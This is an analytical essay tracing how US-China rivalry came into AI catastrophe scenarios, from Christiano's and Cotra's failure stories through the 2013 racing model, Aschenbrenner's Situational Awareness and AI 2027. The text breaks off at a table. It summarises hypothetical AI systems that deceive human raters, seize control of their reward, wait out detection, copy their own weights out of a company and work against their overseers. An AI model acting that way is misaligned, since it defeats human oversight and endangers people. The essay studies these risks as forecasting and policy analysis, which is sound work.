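# United States–China competition in AI catastrophe scenarios since 2023

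## AI failure stories before the rival state appeared

An AI failure scenario is a step-by-step story of how advanced artificial intelligence could lead to disaster, usually because people lose control of systems they have built. Researchers write these stories to test a forecast, explain one to outsiders, or argue for a policy. Since 2024, the best-known scenarios have centered on competition between the United States and China. The stories that AI safety researchers shared from 2019 to 2022 were mostly about companies, some of them unnamed or invented, and governments played a minor role.

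Nearly all of these stories use the same few terms. Training an AI model produces a file of learned numbers, the *model weights*, and anyone who copies that file can run the model. *Compute* means the chips and computing time available to train and run models. *Misalignment* means that an AI system's goals differ from those its developers intended. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human-level cognitive ability, and *superintelligence* means AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. AI could progress quickly from one to the other if AI systems do AI research, because each improved system would also be a better researcher. Such very fast progress is called an *intelligence explosion*. A *lead* is how far ahead one developer or country is of the next, usually measured in months.

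Strictly, a scenario also has dates, and of the four early stories below, only Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) runs year by year. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, wrote an account of 2022, wrote 2023 as if that account were true, and continued in the same way without fixing the ending first. In a later interview about how the story had held up, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier 2026), he granted that a full narrative is far less likely to come true than a few bounded claims. He still thought the exercise worthwhile, because writing every step down can show that a possibility he had dismissed is coherent, or that one he believed in has holes he can't fix.

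### Who acts, and why nobody stops

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) tells a story with no central company. Machine learning helps people pursue what they can measure more than what they care about, so it is better at reducing reported crime, for example, than at reducing actual crime. Corporations, investors, police forces and legislatures come to rely on systems that optimise such measures, which gradually stop reflecting their original purpose. The trouble gets worse in the second half of the story, where training may produce systems that seek influence. These systems would score well, because performing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They behave well only as long as doing so serves that aim, which it no longer does once society could not recover from many automated systems failing together.

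In Christiano's scenario, nobody stops the failure, mainly because nobody can identify when things went wrong. People do get richer for a while, educated people sincerely disagree about whether anything is wrong, and fixing the system requires automation with the same fault. If officials are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would serve as a warning. Christiano devotes one sentence to competition between countries, saying that one that slows down will "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". This is an early form of the later race argument, but he doesn't develop it. He also lists war between states, along with natural disasters and cyberattacks, among the shocks that could set off the final collapse.

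Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) follows a single invented company, Magma, which trains one model, Alex, on human feedback across a wide range of difficult tasks. Human raters make mistakes, so Alex sometimes gets a higher reward by deceiving them than by being straightforward, and training pushes it to deceive them in those cases while looking safe everywhere else. Magma then puts huge numbers of copies of Alex to work on research. Some of that research improves chips and AI models, which yields more and better copies, and the human staff soon lose track of what goes on in the datacentre. At some point, seizing control of the reward becomes a better strategy for Alex than earning it. If Magma catches a premature attempt and penalises it, Alex probably learns to wait longer before trying again.

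Cotra explains Magma's failure to stop with an explicit assumption, "racing forward", under which AI companies train the most powerful models they can without pausing before those models could defeat all of humanity. She adopts it as a starting point for discussion and does not claim that it is true. She gives one sentence to why she doubts companies will pause, saying that someone, "perhaps an authoritarian government", tries to race ahead and everyone else feels some pressure to get there first. She adds that worldwide coordination on more care is possible, with a lot of preparation. A hostile state is therefore already a possible motive for racing in July 2022, though it does nothing in the plot.

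In the fastest of the four stories, Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), the catastrophe results from inattention. A researcher at the fictional firm MoogleBook starts a training run to satisfy a reviewer, then goes out to the bars. Overnight the system begins to model itself on the rogue AIs it has read about and copies its weights to a machine outside the company. Humanity has lost within days. This world has an accord on AI, the Taipei Entente, which requires developers to report large training runs. The run falls below the threshold, to the researcher's relief, since a reportable run would need a month's notice and an ethics board's approval. A powerful AI at a national laboratory notices the danger, but its safety depends on humans auditing its steps, which makes it slow, and the staff who read its warning rerun the analysis before telling their superiors.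 In this story the AI takes its own weights, whereas in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published three years later, China steals an AI's weights.

Kokotajlo's 2021 story names real firms (OpenAI, Google, Facebook, DeepMind), and politics is the obstacle to stopping AI development. AI-driven propaganda and censorship have divided the internet into territories, and Western governments can't act because the same information environment shaped their politicians. Safety tests don't help much, because researchers can set them up so that a model presses a "kill all humans" button, refuses to press it, or explains that Islam is true, and everyone picks the evidence that suits them. The story stops in 2026, unfinished. In a later comment, Kokotajlo said that AI takes over in his incomplete draft covering 2027, and that readers who found the story reasonable had often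 missed where it was heading.

This is also the early story with the most geopolitics in it. Its entry for 2024 describes a "full-on chip battle" between China and the United States, with export controls and tariffs, and has the Chinese Communist Party moving forward its internal estimate of when it could safely annex Taiwan. Neither development matters much to the plot. The chip battle hardly slows hardware progress, and the Chinese chatbots are generally behind the leading Western ones. Without China, the story would reach 2026 in much the same state, which is not true of the scenarios that followed.

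Beating a competitor would not help anyone in any of the four stories, because the system is dangerous whoever owns it. The competitor is there only to explain why the owner keeps going. Christiano and Cotra each give that explanation just one sentence, although a formal version had existed since 2013.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind which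 team succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more capability counts in the race relative to cutting corners on safety.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In the first case, the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it. It also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The expected gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions.

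If each team knows only its own capability *x*, the equilibrium safety level is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so weak teams take risks that strong teams have less need to take. If all teams know one another's capabilities, only the gap Δ between the best team and the second-best matters, and the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to set its safety level Δ below the leader's. When the leader's level is Δ/*e*, the runner-up is indifferent between winning that way and letting the leader win.

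With μ set at 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity usually raise the risk and, more surprisingly, so can more information. In this example, two bitter rivals who know nothing about the state of the race play it safe. With full information, the same two run a five-in-twelve risk, because the leader can see how close its rival is and takes fewer precautions when the gap is small. However, adding teams lowers the risk when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own strength, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. Full information can also be safer than private information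 when skill and enmity both matter little.

As remedies, Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, favouring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little advantage, and building trust "between nations and groups". Nations appear only in that phrase. The "teams" could be anybody, which is part of the reason the model has been used so widely.

The model leaves out a lot, though, and the paper describes it as simplified. Each team chooses its level of precaution once and can't revise it after seeing what the others do. The model assumes that the first AI settles everything and that a given level of precaution gives every team the same odds of avoiding disaster. It excludes enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's triumph. It does show that reasonable people who all dislike disaster can still choose a high chance of it. The chance in any real race depends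 on μ and *e*, and nobody has measured either for AI.

Later work has added some realism. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a survey of research that compares AI with nuclear technology, describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the security dilemma of an arms race with the uncertainty of a patent race. In this model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, much as in the full-information case above. Investment in safety can also raise the total risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

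The full-information case can be restated in calendar time. Suppose the safety work on a new system takes *D* months, during which development stops, and the developer leads its rival by *L* months. The developer can do the work and stay first only if *D* is less than *L*. If the lead is six months and the work takes four, the developer resumes two months ahead. If the lead is only two months, the rival catches up halfway through the work and is two months ahead by the end.

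That calculation assumes the rival keeps going at its old speed. If the rival also pauses, for *R* months, the condition loosens to *D* < *L* + *R*, and proposals for a joint slowdown rely on this arithmetic. Theft tightens the condition, because a rival who copies the weights cuts *L* to almost nothing, however many years the leader spent building it up. Hatz reports that Toby Ord, writing in 2022 about Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, concluded that even Los Alamos-level security would let the key ideas leak and keep rival teams close behind. He therefore rejected plans that put off safety work until just before powerful AI arrives. The least certain number is *D*, the time it takes to make a superintelligence safe. Most leads are long enough if that takes weeks, but none is if it takes ten years.

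The condition also assumes that the developer has to stay first. In the 2013 model, this corresponds to an enmity of 1, where the leader can take exactly as much care as its lead allows. At an enmity of 0.5, it can take twice as much, up to the maximum. How careful the leader can be therefore depends heavily on who is in second place. An American company might reluctantly accept losing to another American company for the sake of a few months' care. The same delay would look much worse if a hostile government were in second place, even if the lead were the same.

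### How governments came into the plot

Scholars had been thinking about states and AI for some years by then. A 2017 study by Allen and Chan, one of the 43 works in Hatz's survey, draws on nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology policy for ways to preserve American leadership while limiting catastrophic risk. Popular talk of an AI arms race was common too. Rival states entered failure stories later, probably because of three developments.

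The first was a policy the United States introduced in October 2022, which restricted the export of advanced AI chips to China. *AI 2027* counts "sweeping AI chip export controls" among the successes of Kokotajlo's 2021 story. The story did predict export controls, but "sweeping" is generous, since it mentions them in only part of one sentence. It also placed them in 2024, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that the restrictions came well before that, in late 2022. For people who write scenarios, compute had been something that companies bought. Now one government was withholding it from another, and writers could base a plot on a chip shortage in China that had a real starting date.

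OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. Kokotajlo later wrote that its reception had put his chatbot-centred story roughly on track, and Collier notes that OpenAI had more than $2 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2023. It is harder to imagine a government overlooking such a firm than overlooking a MoogleBook researcher running a job overnight.

The third development was that forecasts became shorter. Cotra opened her 2022 essay by saying that transformative AI could plausibly arrive in the coming 15 to 30 years, although she set her story in the near future for simplicity. By the spring of 2025, according to *AI 2027*, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Today's chip stocks hardly matter to a forecast spanning thirty years, and no one can say who will govern either country by then, but a writer looking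 five years ahead has to rely mostly on the present chips and leaders. That writer would need to explain leaving out Washington and Beijing. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, put both at the centre, with China as the reason for a project run by the American government.

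## Situational Awareness: a government project to stay ahead of China

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, he disputed that account and had earlier pointed out gaps in the company's security. Two months after he was fired, he published *Situational Awareness*, which gives poor security at the AI companies as one of the main reasons to expect the government to take over.

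*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that AI systems will be able to do AI research by about 2027 and that superintelligence will come soon after. It claims that whoever has superintelligence will be able to defeat anyone who doesn't, and that China is behind but can catch up by building compute and stealing American secrets. It therefore predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the American government will be running a *national project*, meaning an AI programme that a government runs or tightly controls. Aschenbrenner calls it "The Project".

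He describes all this as the single most likely scenario for the rest of the decade, and he attaches dates to it:

| Date | What Aschenbrenner expected |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | AI outperforms college graduates |
| 2026–27 | Washington starts to ask whether it needs a Manhattan Project for AGI |
| End of 2027 | AI can do the work of an AI researcher |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | The Project gets under way |
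| 2028–29 | The intelligence explosion is under way |
| 2030 | Superintelligence exists |

*Situational Awareness* is still more an argument than a story. Its companies and governments are real, unlike Magma or MoogleBook, and it has no plot that runs through to an ending. Disaster appears only in short hypotheticals, such as an imagined report that China has just stolen the weights. Aschenbrenner also wants his readers to secure the companies, build the datacentres in America, and prepare for the Project. He says his main claim about the Project is a prediction, but he heads one part of the chapter "Why The Project is the only way", and prediction and advice are hard to separate in it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such a prediction helps to bring about the dangerous world it describes.

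China is far more central to Situational Awareness than to the early failure stories. Aschenbrenner accepts that AI could escape human control, a problem he worked on for a year at OpenAI. But he rejects a pause because he believes liberty would not survive if Xi Jinping got AGI first.

### From automated research to military dominance

Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027 extends a past trend. He compares GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, released in 2023, to a smart high-school student. He expected compute and better algorithms together to deliver another gain of about 100,000-fold by the end of 2027, roughly the same as the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A second jump of that size could take AI from the level of a smart high-school student to something like an expert researcher.

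He then estimates how many of these researchers a company could run. He assumes tens of millions of AI chips in 2027, which at 2024 prices would generate about a trillion tokens (fragments of words) an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that output equals the thinking of nearly 200 million people. With half the chips set aside for experiments, the rest could run about 100 million automated researchers, compared with the few hundred human researchers at a leading company in 2024.

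Algorithms had been getting about three times more efficient each year, which compounds to about 100,000-fold over a decade. If automated researchers work ten times faster than humans did, they make a decade of progress in a year. Aschenbrenner considers a tenfold speedup a cautious estimate, given that research effort would increase about a millionfold. He therefore expects the step from automated research to superintelligence to take about a year, though possibly a few years or only a few months.

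Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead does in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, but the coalition's equipment was 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner argues that if superintelligence compresses a century of military technology into less than a decade, a country one to three years ahead would have a similar advantage, and he thinks a lead of months might be enough. He extends the argument to nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

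### How China could catch up

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner rated the best Chinese models as equal to those of second-tier American companies. He attributed the gap to a lack of effort so far. Google had looked just as far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but it was a serious competitor a year and a half later.

China would first need compute. Despite American export controls, Chinese factories can make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as the Nvidia A100. Aschenbrenner estimates that Huawei's equivalent delivered two to three times less performance for the money. He thinks China could absorb the extra cost, because fabrication accounts for less than 5% of what Nvidia charges for a chip, and chips make up only 50–60% of the cost of a datacentre. On those figures, even a tenfold rise in fabrication costs would make a datacentre only about a quarter more expensive. He is unsure how many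 such chips China could make.

Electricity may matter more than chips by the end of the decade. *Situational Awareness* projects that the largest training cluster in 2030 would draw about 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production. In the decade before the essay was published, China added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity hardly grew.

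China would also need the algorithms, and Aschenbrenner expects America to be well ahead on those. If the companies keep their methods secret, this lead could be worth a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. Otherwise, China will get the methods with little effort. He disagrees with people who say stolen methods are useless without the practical skill of running huge training jobs. He says Chinese companies already have that skill, and that someone could explain the methods they lack in an hour's phone call. He accepts that Beijing might be incompetent, or might regulate AI heavily because it sees a threat to the Communist Party, but he wouldn't count on either.

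His account of security at the AI companies is alarming and partly anecdotal. He writes that thousands of people could see the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and that some of them talked at parties in San Francisco. His firmer evidence concerns Google, which he considers probably the most secure of the AI companies. A Google employee was accused of stealing AI-related files by pasting them into Apple's Notes app and saving the notes as PDFs. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated its own protection at level 0 on a scale where stopping North Korea takes level 3 and having any chance against the most capable states takes level 4. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national project would involve, also says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories.

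China could use stolen algorithms to train its own models, but with stolen weights it would not need to train them. In Aschenbrenner's worst case, China steals the weights just as AI becomes able to do AI research. It could then run the copied system immediately and start its own intelligence explosion, however far behind it had been.

Stopping a determined state from stealing model weights would take datacentres cut off from all outside networks and guarded like military bases, staff with security clearances, and several people's approval before anyone could run code. Aschenbrenner doesn't believe a company can do this alone. A security expert told him that even after a crash programme by a private company, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. Aschenbrenner answers the complaint that such measures slow research by arguing that a 10% slowdown would still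 leave America with 90% of its progress as an advantage, whereas it would have no advantage if China stole everything. On those numbers the delay would be small, at less than two and a half months over two years. A single company would still hesitate to accept that delay while its American competitors did not.

### How much lead, spent by whom, and when

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead both to keep China from dominating everyone else and to leave time for safety work. He expects the methods that keep current models in line to stop working once AI becomes too clever for people to check. He thinks a two-year lead would let the United States give up part of it, for example by delaying six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, but that with a two-month lead it would have to race.

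The arithmetic works if one accepts his figures. Suppose America is two years ahead of China when AI takes over its AI research, and superintelligence is then a year away. With a six-month stop, America would reach superintelligence in eighteen months, still six months before China automated its research. If the lead were two months, China would pass America during the stop and be four months ahead when American work resumed. If China had just stolen the weights, it would be six months ahead. The claim that a lead gives time for safety work is therefore consistent with the claim that poor security gives the lead away, and America would have that time only if its security were good enough to keep the lead.

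Aschenbrenner offers the six-month figure as an illustration and doesn't derive it from any estimate of how long the safety work would take. He expects researchers to find ways to control AI somewhat smarter than people, and then to use that AI to work out how to control its successors. If he is wrong, the lead he hopes for would only determine which country builds an uncontrolled superintelligence.

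As for who would spend the lead, he is clear that it can't be the companies. OpenAI may be two years ahead of China and only a few months ahead of another American firm, so if it stops for six months it loses to that firm, whatever China is doing. He says the Western companies would have to coordinate before any of them could afford to wait. Merging them into one project would solve this, because the project's lead would then be the whole distance to China. I find this the best argument for the Project in the essay, and it

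 needs no assumption about espionage.

The timing is harder to defend. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner expected the companies to make the key discoveries for AGI within 12 to 24 months and leak them to China in the same period. That period ended in June 2026, and he doesn't expect the Project until the end of that year at the earliest. On his timetable, much of the lead is gone before the Project, the only body able to use it, exists. Protecting the weights also takes years of preparation, so a government that starts in 2027 must either press on with weak security or wait, which uses up more of the lead. He answers that China has not yet tried its hardest to steal secrets, and that companies could stop ordinary spying now and tighten their security with government help as the spying gets worse. That may be right, but it relies on companies making commercial sacrifices that he says most have refused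 to make.

The problem is worse under his faster forecast, in which AI automates research in 2027 and superintelligence arrives in 2028. A Project that begins in 2028 would then start near the end of the intelligence explosion. The dates in his final chapters fit better with a slower version, in which full automation takes an extra year or two. He admits that the US government might not notice the explosion until it is under way, and says that earlier would be better.

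Whoever runs the Project also has to know how big the lead is. Aschenbrenner imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety tests look ambiguous, when intelligence arrives that China has stolen the weights. He doesn't say what they should do. If the report is true, they no longer have a lead that would allow a delay. If it is false and they believe it, they sacrifice safety needlessly. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with full information takes less care as the gap narrows or as it comes to fear a rival's victory more. Aschenbrenner gives his readers strong reasons to fear a Chinese victory and tells them that a few months could decide everything. Officials who believed him would find it very hard to give up six months, even with a twenty-four-month lead.

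An agreement with China could ease the pressure, but *Situational Awareness* calls the hope of an early safety treaty fanciful. It contrasts such a treaty with the arms control of the 1980s, when each superpower kept thousands of warheads and could gain little by cheating and building a few more. Near superintelligence, a country that broke the agreement might win outright within months. The paper proposes that America wait until it is certain to win, then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for safety rules and a ban on rival projects. But the paper also predicts strong incentives to strike first in that period, since a country that sees itself losing has only a short time to disable the winner's datacentres. China would have to receive the offer and trust it before the temptation to strike became too great.

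### The atomic bomb as a precedent

Aschenbrenner compares AI to the American atomic bomb programme throughout the essay, and the comparison works best for how governments come to act on a new technology. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 but couldn't persuade anyone to take it seriously. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the government set up a committee that moved slowly, and the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his experiments. A full-scale effort began in December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow the same pattern, in which a few people recognise its importance early, officials respond late and clumsily, and then an enormous programme starts almost at once. He saw the same pattern in the American response to Covid-19 in March 2020.

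Aschenbrenner also draws a lesson about secrecy from the American atomic bomb programme. In 1940, Szilard talked a reluctant Fermi out of publishing measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, had no published result to check against, and turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner says doomed their programme. The secrecy mattered, but only because the Germans had also made a mistake. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American programme, which made Ord doubt that such secrecy works. Aschenbrenner's example therefore shows a mixed American record of keeping secrets from a determined rival.

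The comparison with the atomic bomb is weaker on theft, because an AI's weights are easier to duplicate than a bomb was. Aschenbrenner asks his readers to imagine the Nazis with an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. A stolen bomb design could save a country some years of work, but the country still needed giant factories to produce uranium or plutonium. Someone who steals an AI's weights has the finished product and needs only chips to run it. This strengthens his case for security, but it also makes a long lead less likely than the bomb programme would suggest.

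A government AI project would also differ from the Manhattan and Apollo projects in funding and ownership. At their peaks, those projects each cost 0.4% of American GDP, equal to about $100 billion today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that this is roughly the yearly investment promised for Stargate, a single datacentre venture. Washington paid for the atomic bomb from the start and owned the result. With AI, it would be taking over an industry that already has investors, customers and foreign staff. Aschenbrenner accepts this and doubts that the government would literally nationalise the companies. He expects an arrangement closer to the one it has with the defence contractors Boeing and Lockheed Martin, with a joint venture that the companies "voluntarily" join.

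A bomb also has no goals. The Manhattan Project's scientists could make serious mistakes, but they didn't have to worry that the bomb would deceive them during testing or copy itself to another laboratory. The AI project would have to win a race while controlling what it was building, and the Manhattan Project offers no model for that control.

The Manhattan Project also offers little reassurance that the winner of a race will slow down. The United States started the programme for fear of a German bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, but the work continued, and the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. By then the programme had built up momentum, and the United States was still trying to end the war with Japan. The leaders of a national AI project could likewise find new reasons to hurry after China had fallen behind.

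Aschenbrenner also cites a nuclear precedent for his plan for the end of the race. He says that America led on nuclear technology, offered help with its peaceful uses, and got an international regime against the spread of weapons in return. But the American lead did not persuade the Soviet Union, its main rival, to forgo the bomb. Washington proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only America had the bomb, and the Soviet Union refused and tested its own in 1949. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, after Britain, France and China had also built bombs, and it has helped limit how many other countries get them.

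### Doubts about the date

Kannegieter (2024), in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objected that the claim of imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) also warned readers about the amount of speculation and projection in the essay, but found it a useful guide to what senior people in Silicon Valley were saying. Aschenbrenner anticipated several such objections, and his replies vary in quality.

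Aschenbrenner takes the objection about compute most seriously. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a hundred million automated researchers would have no more chips than the humans they replaced. His friend James Bradbury asked why, if extra researchers speed things up so much, tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to the best models. Bradbury's own answer is that they lack compute. Aschenbrenner replies that many academics work on the wrong problems and don't know the companies' methods, and that automated researchers would waste fewer experiments on bugs and bad guesses. His argument requires only a tenfold gain in how well they use the chips, far less than the millionfold increase in research effort.

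Another objection is that ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner responds with a rough calculation. Algorithms improved about a hundredfold in four years, while the research staff at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold, so each improvement seems to add more research capacity than the next one requires. But the calculation attributes the whole improvement to people, although by his own trend training compute also grew about a hundredfold over the same period. If the extra experiments this compute allowed accounted for much of the improvement, more researchers without more chips would achieve less than he supposes. This is the same objection Bradbury raises, and Aschenbrenner does not resolve it in the essay.

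He also grants that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, which he thinks would add a couple of years to his timeline. A delay of that size would change the dates but not the argument. A longer one would change more, because it would give companies time to improve their security and the government time to prepare, but would also give China time to build chips and power stations. The timing is a separate question from what governments will do. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a blog post that scores the predictions on evidence up to May 2026, sensibly assesses his forecasting separately from the politics.

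Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in the forecasts through a hedge fund, named after the essay, that he started in 2024 to invest in chips, datacentres and power. The Business Times' *Rise and fall of Situational Awareness* reports that a fall in AI stocks forced the fund to sell most of its public shares in July 2026, many of them to the investment firm Citadel, though it kept private holdings such as a stake in the AI company Anthropic. The Decoder attributes the collapse to borrowed money, so the collapse is weak evidence about whether his view of AI or of China is right.

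### Doubts about the advantage and about the Project

The time needed to build new weapons weakens the claim of a decisive military advantage. Iraq lost in 1991 to weapons that the coalition had already built and trained with. A superintelligence might design a better interceptor, but thousands of them would still have to be manufactured, and Aschenbrenner concedes that robotics might add a few years' delay. If building the new weapons takes three years and China is two years behind, China will have its own superintelligence before America has finished. America's advantage might still be large, but its opponent would also have superintelligence.

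Aschenbrenner replies that early superintelligence might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking alone, before any factory had built anything. His argument then relies heavily on one untested capability. To overcome nuclear deterrence, a country that attacks first must find or disable nearly every warhead, because a handful of survivors could destroy its cities. No government could rehearse such an attack in full. Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of the science or the frictions that might slow things down. Much of his case against stopping depends on the advantage being decisive. If it is merely large, a treaty becomes easier to keep, since a country gains less by cheating, and a few months' delay for safety sacrifices less.

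Even Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government project could handle an intelligence explosion, but he thinks leaving it to startups would be closer to "praying for the best". *America's Superintelligence Project*, based on a year of research, warns that such a project would not be easy to set up and secure. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) treats government control as a starting point that leaves most of the safety work to do, and identifies four priorities and seven safety features that would reduce the risks.

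The more serious doubt is whether the government should hold this much power. Aschenbrenner argues that private control would be worse, because a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government without his employees' help, AI having replaced most of them. An elected government, he argues, is restrained by courts, a legislature and a constitution that have lasted for centuries. He wants Congress involved, and suggests that the Senate confirm the Project's key officials.

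Aschenbrenner counts generals who refuse illegal orders among those restraints, but in his chapter on China he explains that superintelligence would remove this one, because a leader with a perfectly obedient robotic army and police need never fear a coup or a revolt. The same machines would obey an American president. A national project would also leave no rival company with comparable systems to resist a president who misused them. Aschenbrenner does not specify the checks and balances and complains that hardly anyone is working on them, so his case that the Project would be safer depends on institutions that nobody has yet designed.

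## AI 2027: a stolen model, a two-month lead and two endings

Ten months after *Situational Awareness*, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story in which a committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using an AI that is probably working against them. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. The committee splits 6–4, and the story has a separate ending for each outcome. In one, the majority chooses to continue and humanity dies in 2030. In the other, the majority chooses to slow down and people stay in control.

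Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI after his 2021 story. His co-authors were the forecaster Eli Lifland, the Center for AI Policy founder Thomas Larsen, the Harvard student Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the others' material to make it livelier. They invented the two main companies to avoid singling out real ones. OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of other American companies, and DeepCent leads in China.

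### How the authors wrote it

AI 2027 follows the period-by-period method Kokotajlo used in 2021, but with more people and more drafts. Its authors started the story over many times until they had a version they thought plausible. They finished the disastrous ending first, then wrote the hopeful one from roughly the same starting point. They say their goal is predictive accuracy and that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation".

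*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical work. In a tabletop exercise, players act as governments and companies and decide, turn by turn, what their side does. The authors say, plausibly, that the games made them think far more concretely about the subject than people usually do. The games would be better evidence about how a crisis ends if readers knew how often the players raced, made a deal or lost control. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute encouraged Kokotajlo to compile those statistics from his notes.

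*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, describes what facilitators saw in 43 games of a separate series, Intelligence Rising, over four years. Races were destabilising, cybersecurity was very important, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. All of this also happens in *AI 2027*. The two differ more on treaties. International agreements recurred in Intelligence Rising, although players had trouble making them robust. In *AI 2027*, human negotiators never reach one by themselves, and the AIs design the only treaty in each ending. Different rules or different players could explain the contrast. Neither set of games is strong evidence about real governments, since a player who knows that nobody will die may gamble, or make peace, more readily than a president would.

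When *AI 2027* was published, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that can do the work of the best human programmers was 2030. A commenter in *thoughts on ai 2027*, the LessWrong discussion of Harms's review, explains how both can be true. If there is an 80% chance that something delays AI, spread over eight possible obstacles at 10% each, the story without any obstacle has a 20% chance. It is unlikely, but still twice as likely as any other single story. The authors also think the progress they describe in 2027 could be up to five times faster or slower.

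The two-month lead is the same kind of choice. AI 2027 could have made it one month or eight, and the plot depends much more on the length of the lead than on the year.

### From six months behind to two

In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, which it built up by smuggling chips, buying older ones and making its own, which are about three years behind the best. DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. The General Secretary has never trusted software companies, but hawks in the Communist Party persuade him to commit fully to AI, and he begins to nationalise Chinese AI research. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent, where they share methods, data and chips. More than 80% of China's new AI chips go to a guarded zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power station.

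China therefore has a national project well before the United States does. Aschenbrenner had urged Washington to start one to stay ahead of Beijing. In AI 2027, Beijing starts first because it is behind, while OpenBrain remains a private company with a defence contract.

Chinese spies already collect OpenBrain's algorithmic secrets without much trouble. Stealing the weights is harder, and China's leaders expect to manage it only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They could take the current model, Agent-1, but decide to wait for a better one, at the risk of losing access. In February 2027, with help from insiders, China steals Agent-2, which can triple the speed at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms. OpenBrain detects the transfer too late to stop it. The US President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, but they do little damage because China has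 cut its main datacentres off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

The theft reduces the American lead from about six months to almost nothing, as Aschenbrenner feared. China's DeepCent now has the same model as OpenBrain but only about half the compute, and by August it is two months behind again.

AI 2027 uses a multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress. A multiplier of 10 means that a company improves its algorithms as much in one month as it would in ten months without AI help. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and more compute accounts for the rest.

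| Date | Share of world AI compute | Research multiplier | China's position |
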